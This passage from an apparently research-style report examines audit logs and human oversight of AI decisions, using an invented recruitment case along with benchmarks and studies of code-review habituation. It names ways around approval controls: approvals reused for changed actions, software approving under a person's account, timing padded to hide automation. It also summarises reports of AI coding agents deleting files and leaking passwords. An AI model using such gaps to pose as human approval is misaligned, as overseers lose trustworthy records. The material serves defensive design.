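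The hash of the displayed material is useless without a copy of the page. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, another post on the Futurium site, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show what a clinician saw six months after the clinician overrode an AI recommendation. Royce Priem replies there that this information exists only at the moment of decision and that nobody can reconstruct it from later documentation. This argument may overstate the difficulty if the company archives every version of its screens along with the data. But if the vendor redesigns the review page in June and nobody kept the old one, the score alone won't show whether the page used in March displayed the application or only a link to it.

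So the HR system should save a copy of the page when sending it to the recruiter. It can store the copy in an ordinary database, where the company can later erase it, and put only a salted hash in the log. The hash covers what the server sent, not how far down the page the recruiter scrolled.

The letter's entry, A-6004, does not exist yet at 10:14, so the HR system cannot put the entry's number in the last field. Instead, the system can create the letter job when the recruiter confirms, write the job's number into R-2208, and have the mail program copy that number into A-6004.

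### Approving one version and sending another

Suppose the vendor fixes a fault in the tool at noon and rescores the applications. The applicant now gets 63, and the tool recommends an interview. At 18:00 the mail program sends a rejection to everyone whose case has the status "confirmed". The log then contains a genuine approval and a genuine letter, but the recruiter approved the rejection when the applicant's score was still 41.

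Careless software can easily apply an old approval to a different action. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of guidance from the software security organisation OWASP, includes sample code that correctly holds a sensitive action until the user confirms it and returns the action's parameters for display. However, the code checks only a general flag, "user_confirmed", which does not record what the user confirmed. If a programmer copied the code unchanged and the flag stayed set, a later action with different parameters would go through on the old confirmation.

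Software developers face the same problem with changes to shared code. A developer proposes a change in a "pull request", a colleague approves it, and the platform merges it into the main version. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines the documentation of four AI coding tools and the code-hosting platform GitHub, as well as seven providers' terms for users. GitHub can merge a change automatically once the required reviews and tests are complete, possibly after the approver has turned to other work. It cancels the automatic merge if someone without write permission adds to the change. But people with that permission, and AI agents working on the change, can add code after the approval without cancelling the merge. GitHub has optional settings that would close this gap, including one that dismisses an approval when the code changes. Farrag and Saber infer from the documentation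 that these settings are off by default.

A hash can tie an approval to one version of an action. ai-tool-guard, software that holds an AI agent's actions for approval, hashes the tool's name together with its arguments, the values the tool will act on. The approver can edit the arguments while approving, but the original hash then no longer matches what the agent will do, so the log needs a second hash for the edited version. The software also treats the approver's identity as optional, which would be a poor choice for recruitment.

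The logistics company's mail program could check each case at 18:00, before sending the letter. For APP-7315, it would hash the letter and compare the result with e05b in R-2208, then check that M-90312 was still the latest score. If either check failed, the program would return the case to the recruiter. Old requests should also expire, but the time limit has to suit the work. The default in ai-tool-guard is five minutes, so a request created with the score at 02:00:05 would have expired long before the recruiter arrived.

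### Approvals issued by software

An approval can also come from a program. Cursor, one of the four tools that Farrag and Saber studied, includes a product that rates the risk of a pull request and can approve it if the risk is below a threshold the user sets. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion. A reader of the documented record cannot reliably tell a program's approval from a person's.

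GitHub's log has a field that marks an actor as an AI agent. But Cursor's automation can run under the account of the user who configured it, and Farrag and Saber found no page stating that GitHub would mark an approval by this automation as an agent's. The documented entry for a submitted review also has no field for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or for what the reviewer assessed.

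These findings come from documentation, and the platforms may record more in practice. Claims that documentation omits something are also easy to get wrong. The study originally made eight such claims, and later readings of the collected pages refuted five.

The recruitment log could easily have the same weakness. If recruiter 07 set up a rule in January that confirmed every rejection with a score below 45, and the rule ran under her account, R-2208 would still contain her account number and the word "confirmed". A short interval between the two times might reveal the rule, but a programmer can add a 12-second delay. The recruiter might also let an AI agent work through the queue in her logged-in browser. Claude Code already posts replies to code reviews under the user's own GitHub account, with only a label in the text to distinguish them from the user's own replies.

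Automatic confirmation may be reasonable for some tasks, but the log has to record it. Software should act under its own account, and its log entries should name the rule it applied, the rule's version and the person who set the rule. For decisions that only a person may make, the HR system could require the recruiter to touch a physical security key each time. This would make it much harder for a program to approve a case alone, but it wouldn't show that the recruiter had read anything.

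Farrag and Saber also distinguish between whether the system refuses to proceed without a check and whether a person performs that check. An approval record should keep these two facts separate. The logistics company could truthfully claim that no letter can leave without a confirmation even if a program had issued all 190 confirmations.

### Boilerplate, surveillance and false entries

A company that demands a written reason for every rejection may soon have 190 records that all say "does not meet requirements". Farrag and Saber cite work by Romanchuk and Bondar on "ritual review", in which a reviewer's approvals no longer reflect any understanding of the case. That work has no data on how often this happens. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that constant requests for approval can produce habituation and superficial consent. They suggest concentrating human attention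 on steps that are uncertain, consequential or hard to reverse. This helps less in recruitment, where every rejection is consequential for the applicant.

Solozobov's schema calls for reasons mainly when somebody overrides the system, which avoids most of the boilerplate but makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A recruiter with 240 applications to review could agree with one click but would have to write a justification each time she disagreed, giving her an incentive to agree even when she had doubts. Reasons would also be missing for confirmations, where human judgement is most in doubt.

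It seems better to ask for the same short reason either way and require it to cite something in the application. "Required certificate missing, question 6" takes no longer to select from a list than "does not meet requirements", and anyone with the application can check it. If the software fills in the reason from the tool's explanation, the entry should record that it did, because otherwise the tool's reasoning will appear under the recruiter's name.

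The company could ask for a longer explanation in a random tenth of cases, or 24 of the 240. It should choose them after the recruiter has decided, since she might take more care over a case she knows somebody will examine. But she then has to justify a decision she has already made, and may come up with a better reason than the one she had.

A more serious objection is that every field about the recruiter's judgement also measures how she works, including her pace and how often she disagrees with the tool. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by Chappidi and colleagues showing that record-keeping for accountability can change how organisations work, create concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. It could also make the evidence less reliable, because a recruiter who knows that approving a case in 12 seconds looks bad can open it, do something else and confirm it later.

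Ojewale and colleagues argue that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers and that access to them must be proportionate and auditable. Shi and DiFranzo suggest separate views for different readers, all linked to the same action identifier. At the logistics company, the applicant might see the decision, the reason and how to challenge it, while the recruiter's manager would see monthly team figures. An auditor could open the full entry under the number 07, but HR would need the works council's agreement to look up the name. The system would log every lookup. In Germany, works councils have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so a company there would have to negotiate rules like these anyway.

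A pseudonym such as "Recruiter 07" hides a person's identity only in a large enough group. In an office with two recruiters, everybody will know who Recruiter 07 is.

Sampling would reduce the monitoring further, although it goes against Solozobov's advice to keep complete records of high-stakes decisions. If the company kept exact times and saved screens for only one case in ten, a manager could still learn how recruiters generally work, but there would be a 90% chance that those details were missing for APP-7315 when the applicant complained. For rejections, the company would probably do better to keep the full entry every time, tightly restrict who can open it, and sample only the follow-up checks, such as having a second recruiter assess an application without seeing the first decision.

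Finally, any of these fields can be false. Janssen concedes that the criterion "buys legibility, not truthfulness". But a false entry with many specific fields is easier to expose than the bare word "confirmed", because other records can contradict it, which is why the sample entry has a third column. The most useful records are those outside the company's control, such as the vendor's log, the mail provider's log and any copy of the application that the applicant kept. If that copy shows the answer "yes" to question 6, the applicant can challenge the stated reason without access to the company's log.

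## Measured costs and gaps of working audit logs

The fuller version of R-2208 helps the company only if the entry still exists when the applicant complains. Shaw's crash tests showed that a log can lose decisions the system has already announced. The operating system usually keeps a new entry in memory for a while, so the HR system has to force it onto the disk before continuing, and forced writes are slow.

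### When a system can confirm that a record exists

Beshane, like Shaw, concludes that a system must save a record before telling its caller that the record exists if the evidence is to survive a crash. The caller has to wait for the save even if the system queues or signs the record, because the same crash can erase the queue and the signature.

Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks requests to an AI system against a policy and returns each decision with a signed receipt. It has three modes:

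- **Buffered:** the program hands the record to the operating system and marks the receipt "durable=false".
- **Data sync:** the program forces the record's contents onto the disk, then marks the receipt "durable=true".
- **Full sync:** the program also forces out the file's metadata, such as the time of its last change, before issuing the same receipt.

The company could plausibly blame the missing entry for R-2208 on a power cut in March if the works council held a buffered receipt, but not easily if the receipt were durable. Even a durable receipt depends on the disk, since some disks report a write as finished while the data are still in temporary memory. The prototype also keeps no copy on a second machine, so it offers no protection if the disk breaks.

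When a forced write fails, for instance because the disk is full, the prototype stops accepting requests so that it never leaves a gap in the numbering. At the logistics company, a full disk would halt all rejections until somebody fixed it. That seems acceptable in recruitment, but a hospital might not want a full disk to stop its triage tool.

### What a forced write costs

Beshane tested the prototype on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, using one, four or eight threads (parallel workers) and prompts of three lengths. Each combination ran 20 times in random order, with 1,000 measured requests per run. With four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes, the results were:

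| Mode | Median latency | Slowest 1% took at least | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check without a record | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Data sync | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Full sync | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

The buffered figures already include hashing and signing, so almost all of the extra 16 milliseconds comes from forcing records onto the disk one at a time. The two sync modes perform alike, probably because the prototype is written in Rust, which sends the disk the same command for both modes on Apple computers. The modes may differ more on other systems.

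Adding threads left throughput near 243 forced writes a second but raised median latency from about 4 ms with one thread to 16 ms with four and 32 ms with eight. Writes happen one at a time, and at 243 a second each takes about 4.1 ms, so with four threads a request waits for its own write and three others, or about 16.5 ms.

The prototype splits its log into several files, called shards, and assigns records to them in rotation. But all the shards share one sequence of numbers. A thread needs a lock to take the next number and holds the lock until its write is finished, so only one thread can write at a time. This preserves a single order across all the files, which separate partitions would not, but extra files add no speed.

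Sealing adds much less overhead because the system does it in batches and nobody has to wait for it. Putting 100,000 records under one signed Merkle root took 97 ms, or about a thousandth of a millisecond per record. At that rate, the hourly seals sent to the works council would take almost no computing time.

Beshane acknowledges the test's limits. The policy was a simple text-matching rule, and no AI model ran. The benchmark left out network delays, and each thread waited for an answer before sending its next request, so the test did not measure what happens when requests arrive faster than the log can save them. The prototype also cannot prove that a model produced the recorded output, or stop whoever holds the signing key from leaving out records before a seal.

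An earlier paper by Beshane on RuntimeGuard-AI made performance claims that the released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane has withdrawn those claims and removed the component for zero-knowledge proofs (which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it), calling it a dummy. The new benchmark's figures are easier to trust because Beshane chose the main comparison in advance and hashed the source code and raw results. However, they all come from one computer, and a server drive with backup power for its temporary memory could be much faster, while a network drive could be slower.

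### Forced writes in a hiring or lending service

At 243 forced writes a second, a log could take about 21 million entries a day if they arrived evenly. Real traffic has peaks. Suppose that all of a service's decisions fall within eight working hours (28,800 seconds) and that the busiest moments are five times the average. The peak load is then:

`forced writes per second = decisions per day × forced entries per decision × 5 / 28,800`

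APP-7315 produced six entries, so the table starts with six per decision:

| Decisions per day | Forced entries per decision | Peak forced writes per second | Share of Beshane's 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 6 | 104 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,042 | 429% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 174 | 71% |

On these assumptions, one such machine could force every entry to disk for about 233,000 decisions a day. If requests arrive at random and each write takes the same time s, the average wait before a write starts is s × u / (2 × (1 − u)), where u is the share of capacity in use. At 100,000 decisions a day, u is 43%, so the average wait would be 1.5 ms and the write itself would take 4.1 ms, both too short for a recruiter who spends 12 seconds on an application to notice.

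The logistics company could therefore force every entry with little delay. Its overnight run wrote two M entries for each of 240 applications, and forcing all 480 would have taken two seconds. A vendor that serves hundreds of employers could probably do the same.

An online lender making a million decisions a day could not force every entry to disk with this design. If it forced only the last entry before acting on each decision, the load would fall to 71%. When all of a case's entries are in one file, forcing the last one normally saves the earlier ones too. But if the score and the approval are in different partitions, as in the invented log, a crash could preserve the approval and lose the score it refers to.

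Many databases instead collect waiting entries and force them out together. At the lender's peak of 1,042 entries a second, slightly more than four would arrive during each 4.1 ms write. If larger writes took no longer, each entry would wait for at most two writes, or about 8 ms. Beshane's prototype forces each record separately, so the benchmark does not show how well grouping entries would work.

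The logs take up little storage. The flight recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues adds 512 bytes per event. At 100,000 decisions a day with six entries each, that is 307 MB a day, or about 56 GB over the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period. Saved copies of the recruiters' screens would take up far more space.

### Entries lost under heavy load

The lender could also give each partition its own lock. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, ACM CCS 2025) presents Nitro, a tamper-evident log for Linux servers that does something similar for each processor core. Nitro records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. Such a log might show that an administrator's program opened the database file containing R-2207, but it would not show that recruiter 07 confirmed a rejection.

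A busy server makes so many system calls that loggers often discard entries they cannot process in time. The logger Nitro signs each entry immediately, before an intruder who has just broken in can alter it. Each core signs its own entries with its own changing key, so no core waits for another. The signed entries stay in memory at first. Each core passes them to a shared buffer every 200 milliseconds, which passes them on for storage every second.

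The researchers ran Nitro on virtual machines with 36 cores and repeated each experiment 30 times. Seven stress tests included a simulated mail server and the compilation of the Linux kernel, and other tests used everyday programs such as the Firefox browser. These are the shares of log data lost in the stress tests:

| System | Tamper-evident | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier system | Yes | 31% to 98% |
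| eAudit, built for speed | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's signatures added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2 also increased processor time by 16% to 895%. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with everyday programs. To find out why, they switched its main features on and off in the mail server test. With 16 threads, separate signing on each core accounted for 80% of the variation in running time. This suggests that a single lock can add substantial running time even when nothing waits for the disk.

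When each core signs separately, it keeps its own sequence, and the reader has to merge the sequences by timestamp. In the stress tests, the merged log showed the same relationships between events as a central log. But all the cores were in one machine, and the method depends on their clocks agreeing or differing by a known amount. The test therefore doesn't show that the method would work for a vendor and an employer whose clocks are 20 seconds apart.

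Nitro's low loss figures count only entries dropped because the system was overloaded. A signed entry still in memory would also be lost in a power cut or other crash. A 2% loss may be tolerable for system calls but would be too high for approvals. If the HR system lost 2% of its 190 confirmations, about four applicants would have rejection letters with no record of approval.

### The cost of a simple hash chain

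Ojewale and colleagues published a small Python library, llm-audit-trail, to show that developers can add an audit trail to existing software with few changes. One component records the steps of model training. Another records requests to a running model as hashes, along with the response time, and a command-line tool lets staff enter approvals. All of them write to one hash-chained text file, and a checker reports the first entry that does not match.

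The paper calls the overhead modest but gives no measurements. It also describes scale as an open challenge, because systems in continuous use can produce millions of records. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a similar library that draws on this work, and reports its overhead. Recording a hash-chained event took 22 microseconds on one processor core, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding an unprotected event to a list in memory. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

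Other prototypes give figures of a similar size. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per event. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for AI agents that work across organisations, took about 174 microseconds on a laptop to run all its checks on a request, mostly to verify signatures. The machines and tasks differ too much to rank the prototypes. But a forced write to disk took about 4,100 microseconds on Beshane's computer, so for a company concerned about the speed of its audit log, the disk is a better place to start than the cryptography.

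The tests also confirm that a hash chain alone does not reveal entries missing from its end. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure*, the checker caught changed entries and forged signatures but missed such deletions. Nakrani reports that AuditWeave caught all 500 test deletions and explains that a deletion breaks the link to the next event. This explanation does not cover the last event, which has no next event. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying their chain also confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but for the plain file in their library, that would require an outside record such as an hourly seal.

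### What one company installed in 32 hours

These benchmarks do not include the effort of fitting a log into a company's existing software. *Engaged AI Governance* reports that effort for a startup with about ten people in development and related roles. The startup's products are not high-risk under the AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare early.

Two developers installed the tracing software Langfuse on the company's own cloud servers in two working days, or about 32 person-hours. They ran into a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer deadline was close. The software now records the inputs, outputs, response times and costs of calls to language models, so the developers no longer have to rely on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors.

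The 32 hours of work did not produce a tamper-evident log. Bindschaedler and colleagues list Langfuse among the tools designed on the assumption that the operator can change its own logs. The figure also excludes maintenance, and the study followed the work for only eight weeks. One of the study's two authors was the company's AI governance officer, who had unusual access but also a stake in the outcome. A bank with decades-old software might need far more time, and one startup's figure is no basis for estimating how much more.

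The log identifies only the customer organisation, not the individual overseer. Recording the overseer's identity would take work beyond the 32 hours, because both the sign-in system and the logging would have to change.

This gap is unsurprising, since the developers at a 90-minute workshop rated logging as valuable because it would help them find faults. An engineer tracing a bad output rarely needs to know who reviewed it. The team considered human oversight largely built into the product already and planned to document it with screenshots and workflow diagrams. Other companies that design their logs mainly for debugging will probably also record the model in detail and include very little about the people who check its work.

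## What approval records show about reviewers at work

Software development is an exception because code-hosting platforms such as GitHub record who reviewed a proposed change, when, and with what verdict and comments, and anyone can read these records for open-source projects. Programmers now review a great deal of AI-written code on these platforms, so researchers can follow the same reviewers for months as they check a machine's work.

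### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how people reviewed pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. It covers the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and who together submitted 11,429 reviews in about seven months of 2025.

The researchers compared the early half of each reviewer's history with the late half. They also sorted all the reviews into ten groups (deciles) by how many AI-written changes the reviewer had already dealt with, and compared those groups.

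| Measure | Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change | First and tenth deciles | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and tenth deciles | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | First and tenth deciles | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from submission to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

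Most of the reviews that weren't approvals were comments without a verdict, so a 30% approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. The comparison of halves is more reliable than the deciles because it compares each reviewer's later reviews with their own earlier ones. The deciles pool everyone's reviews, and the last ones may consist mostly of reviews by the busiest people. Between the two halves, the approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%.

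### Waiting and reading

The last row of the table measures the time from when the AI agent submits a change to when the reviewer responds, which includes nights, meetings and every other task in the queue. An auditor who had only this row could not tell from its more than threefold increase whether the reviewers had become more careful.

Suppose a reviewer opens a change after 3 hours and 44 minutes and reads it for ten minutes. Later in the year, she opens a similar change after 13 hours and 28 minutes and reads it for two. Elapsed time has risen from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but her reading time has fallen by 80%. Yu and colleagues suspect something like this happened, although they did not measure reading time. The eight hours between the score and the click in APP-7315 are also misleading, because elapsed time includes the wait before reading begins.

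Meta (2022) describes separate measures of how long a change waits for reviewers to act ("Time In Review") and how long they spend looking at it ("Eyeball Time"). Meta wanted to shorten the wait, and it tracked viewing time to make sure reviewers did not speed up by rubber-stamping. One measure can change without the other. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested a new way of choosing reviewers on 5,372 risky changes at Meta (*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*). Active viewing time rose by about 11%, but the time from publishing a change to merging it did not change significantly.

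### Did the reviewers relax, or did the code improve?

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in approvals:

- **Justified trust:** reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good.
- **Workload:** reviewers still deliberated, but a growing backlog delayed them and pushed them towards approval in the end.
- **Habituation:** after many good experiences, reviewers approved by reflex and inspected less.

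They favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more often but keep inspecting just as thoroughly.

More approvals and fewer comments don't by themselves show that reviewers are looking less hard, because better code would also produce both. Some comments also aren't criticism. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the same collection of pull requests and found that about 28% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent.

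In January 2025, reviewers approved AI-written changes at a rate of 30.7% and human-written changes in the same projects at a rate of 37.8%. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and by July the rate for AI-written changes had risen to 41.7%. So reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about all code. But the same gap would open if the AI agents' code improved and the human-written code did not.

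Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, reasoning that better code would show up as an effect of the date. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. This is weak evidence, because experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews with which to distinguish their effects.

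The study has no direct measure of whether the code improved, as its authors acknowledge. The code may have improved, because the agents received updates during 2025. The median size of the changes stayed flat, but changes of the same length can differ in quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a 2026 study, found that merge rates rose over time for two agents and fell for two others. This is only weak outside evidence, because the results are mixed and merge rates also depend on the reviewers whose judgement is in question.

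*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at one software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of changes that received a written human comment in review fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of changes that undid earlier ones, a rough measure of outcomes, did not rise. The decline in human review apparently caused no sudden drop in quality, perhaps because automated reviewers had taken over much of the work. He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, including those that nobody has found yet.

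*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed programmers and found that they were less willing to accept AI-written revisions than human-written ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automated tests. Reviewers can sincerely hold that view and still approve such a revision without an explanation when it is their fortieth of the day, so their own accounts don't settle how they review at work.

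### Approvals that went wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI coding agents mishandling files, for example by deleting personal documents or leaking passwords. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the prompt did not show what the action would do (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show the instructions inside that file, so even an attentive user can't judge what running it will do. A recruiter who sees "score 41, reject" without the application has much the same problem.

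The reports cannot show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about an agent that handled their files correctly and nobody counted the approvals that prevented harm. The user was usually not the only cause, since the model was a contributing cause in 168 reports and the software around it in 218.

### Five indicators and their two readings

An auditor can calculate several indicators from a company's approval log, provided that it also records when each case was open on the screen. Each of them has an innocent explanation:

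| Indicator | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low override rate | The tool is nearly always right | Recruiters confirm whatever it recommends |
| Short active viewing time | One missing requirement settles the case | Nobody read the application |
| Long run of approvals | Similar cases came up together | The recruiter stopped looking |
| Large differences between reviewers | They handle different kinds of vacancy | The result depends on who opens the case |
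| Many approvals in the same second | The recruiter read the cases first and confirmed them together | She selected the whole list and clicked once |

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations people reviewed, so it needs a consistent definition of an override. Rewording a rejection letter, for example, should not count the same as inviting the applicant to an interview. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording joint work by people and AI agents, marks whether a reviewer kept the decision but changed how it was expressed, or replaced the decision.

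A high override rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. Reviewers may reject good output, or reject output for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests from AI agents reflected a clear failure by the agent.

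The spread of viewing times is more useful than the average. If recruiter 07 spends 12 seconds on applicants without the required certificate and four minutes on borderline ones, she is probably adjusting her effort to the case. If she spent 12 seconds on every applicant, that would be much harder to defend.

Yu and colleagues suggest that teams flag long runs of approvals for a second look. The likelihood of such a run depends on how often the reviewer normally disagrees. If a reviewer overrides 5% of recommendations and the cases are independent, the chance that any given 190 cases pass without an override is 0.95^190, or about one in 17,000. At an override rate of 1%, it is about 15%. Using the same threshold for every reviewer would therefore raise many false alarms about people who work with an accurate tool. It would also miss a recruiter who overrides every fiftieth case to avoid an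 audit.

Approval rates can differ greatly between reviewers. Of the 400 reviewers in the GitHub study, 52 never approved an AI-written change and five always did. Some of the 52 may have left comments and let a colleague decide whether to approve. A company can rule out most such explanations by randomly assigning comparable applications to recruiters. If one recruiter then overrides 8% of recommendations and another 0.5% over many cases, differences in the applications are unlikely to explain the gap.

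Batch approvals are the easiest to investigate. The auditor checks whether the recruiter opened each of the 190 cases before approving the batch, and for how long. Zhong and colleagues favour one kind of batch review, in which their system holds back an agent's changes to files until the user can see the combined result and accept or discard it. Making one informed decision at the end may be better than approving many steps without understanding them. Fewer approvals can also mean that people have changed how they supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of this coding agent stop approving each step but interrupt it more often. An auditor who counted only approvals would miss these interruptions.

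### A 1% override rate

Suppose recruiters review 1,000 recommendations and override ten of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every recommendation is either right or wrong and that reversing a wrong one corrects it. The result depends on how often the tool is wrong and on which ten cases the recruiters choose:

| | Tool wrong 1% of the time | Tool wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
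| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions if all ten overrides are right | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions if the recruiters pick ten cases at random | About 20 | About 108 |
| Wrong decisions if all ten overrides are mistaken | 20 | 110 |

With the better tool, a 1% override rate is compatible both with perfect oversight and with recruiters doubling the number of errors. With the worse tool, even if every override is correct, recruiters catch only one error in ten. The log contains the same 990 confirmations and ten overrides in all three cases.

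If e is the tool's error rate, o the override rate and p the share of overrides that are right, the final error rate is:

`e + o − 2 × o × p`

Overrides therefore reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. The log supplies o, but someone has to check cases to find e and p.

Polish job centres had a similar override rate. Between 2014 and 2019, they used software that scored unemployed people and determined what help they could apply for, according to GISWatch. Clerks could refuse the result, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors. An approval log would record neither, so the override rate alone might suggest that the system was accurate.

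### Checking the decisions themselves

The simplest independent check is to give a second recruiter a random sample of confirmed cases without showing the score or the first decision. For the tool that is wrong 10% of the time, with ten correct overrides, about 9% of the confirmed recommendations are still wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. Fifty cases are too few to judge the better tool, because if the recruiters had picked their overrides at random, about 1% of confirmations would be wrong and the sample would contain no errors about 60% of the time.

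A company can also test reviewers by planting cases with known errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which could simply mean that most commands are safe. In the company's test, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that had been planted. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check, but the test is still useful because the right answer was known.

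Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the tool's real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted errors. If recruiters miss 60% of the tool's own errors and 20% of planted ones, the ratio is three, which suggests that the recruiters tend to miss the same things the tool does. Ghanem adds that people who read the machine's verdict before forming a view are no longer independent of it. Recruiter 07 saw the score and recommendation as soon as she opened the case.

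Code review resembles recruitment in the ways that seem most likely to wear down attention: a long queue, output that is usually acceptable, and a button that makes agreeing easy. But the GitHub percentages are not estimates of how recruiters behave, because programmers on GitHub often choose what to review, can comment without deciding, and have automated tests to rely on.

The larger difference is that mistakes in code review are easier to discover. Faulty code that a reviewer approves goes into use, where it may crash or force somebody to undo the change. When a company wrongly rejects an applicant, it never learns how well she would have done the job. It can check whether she really lacked the certificate, but it can check a judgment like "less suitable than the others" only against a second recruiter's opinion. Two recruiters with the same training may both agree with the tool and still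 be wrong.

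## What experiments show about human reviewers

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer in advance and can score each approval as correct or mistaken. A company can rarely do this with the approvals in its own log. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that people may not agree on what an unbiased hiring decision would have been, so it is hard to prove that a tool unduly influenced a reviewer. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

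### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The experiment closest to the invented case comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. To establish the right answers, the researchers first had 528 other people play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a small loan to repay.

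Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The screen showed gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. HR staff earned more if their chosen applicant had completed more sums, and bankers if theirs had repaid more. There were three conditions:

- 460 professionals chose without AI.
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
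- 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Few recruiters get this warning from a vendor.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums completed by the applicants HR staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
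| Points repaid by the applicants bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and AI advice did not improve their choices. They followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time. The table probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers did not test the models on people outside the training data.

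The generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, even with an override rate of about 45% on the strongest recommendations. An auditor who saw only the log of these choices might take that rate as evidence of vigorous oversight. The generic AI also shifted choices towards men, though the size of that shift is less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that it created a bias against women, but in their detailed results an existing preference for women shrank overall and reversed only among male professionals. The fair AI reduced the gender bias, but German professionals remained biased against Italians.

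The professionals overrode many recommendations but did not single out the discriminatory ones. They followed both AIs equally often and rated them equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which AI they were using. How much they said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed it. A checkbox in R-2208 for the recruiter to state that she decided independently would therefore be weak evidence that she did.

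The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, cites a contrasting experiment in which people using a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The 90% is a maximum and the 55% is an average, so they are not directly comparable. But the AI's bias influenced decisions in both experiments, which suggests that the agreement rate does not reliably show whether reviewers filter out bias.

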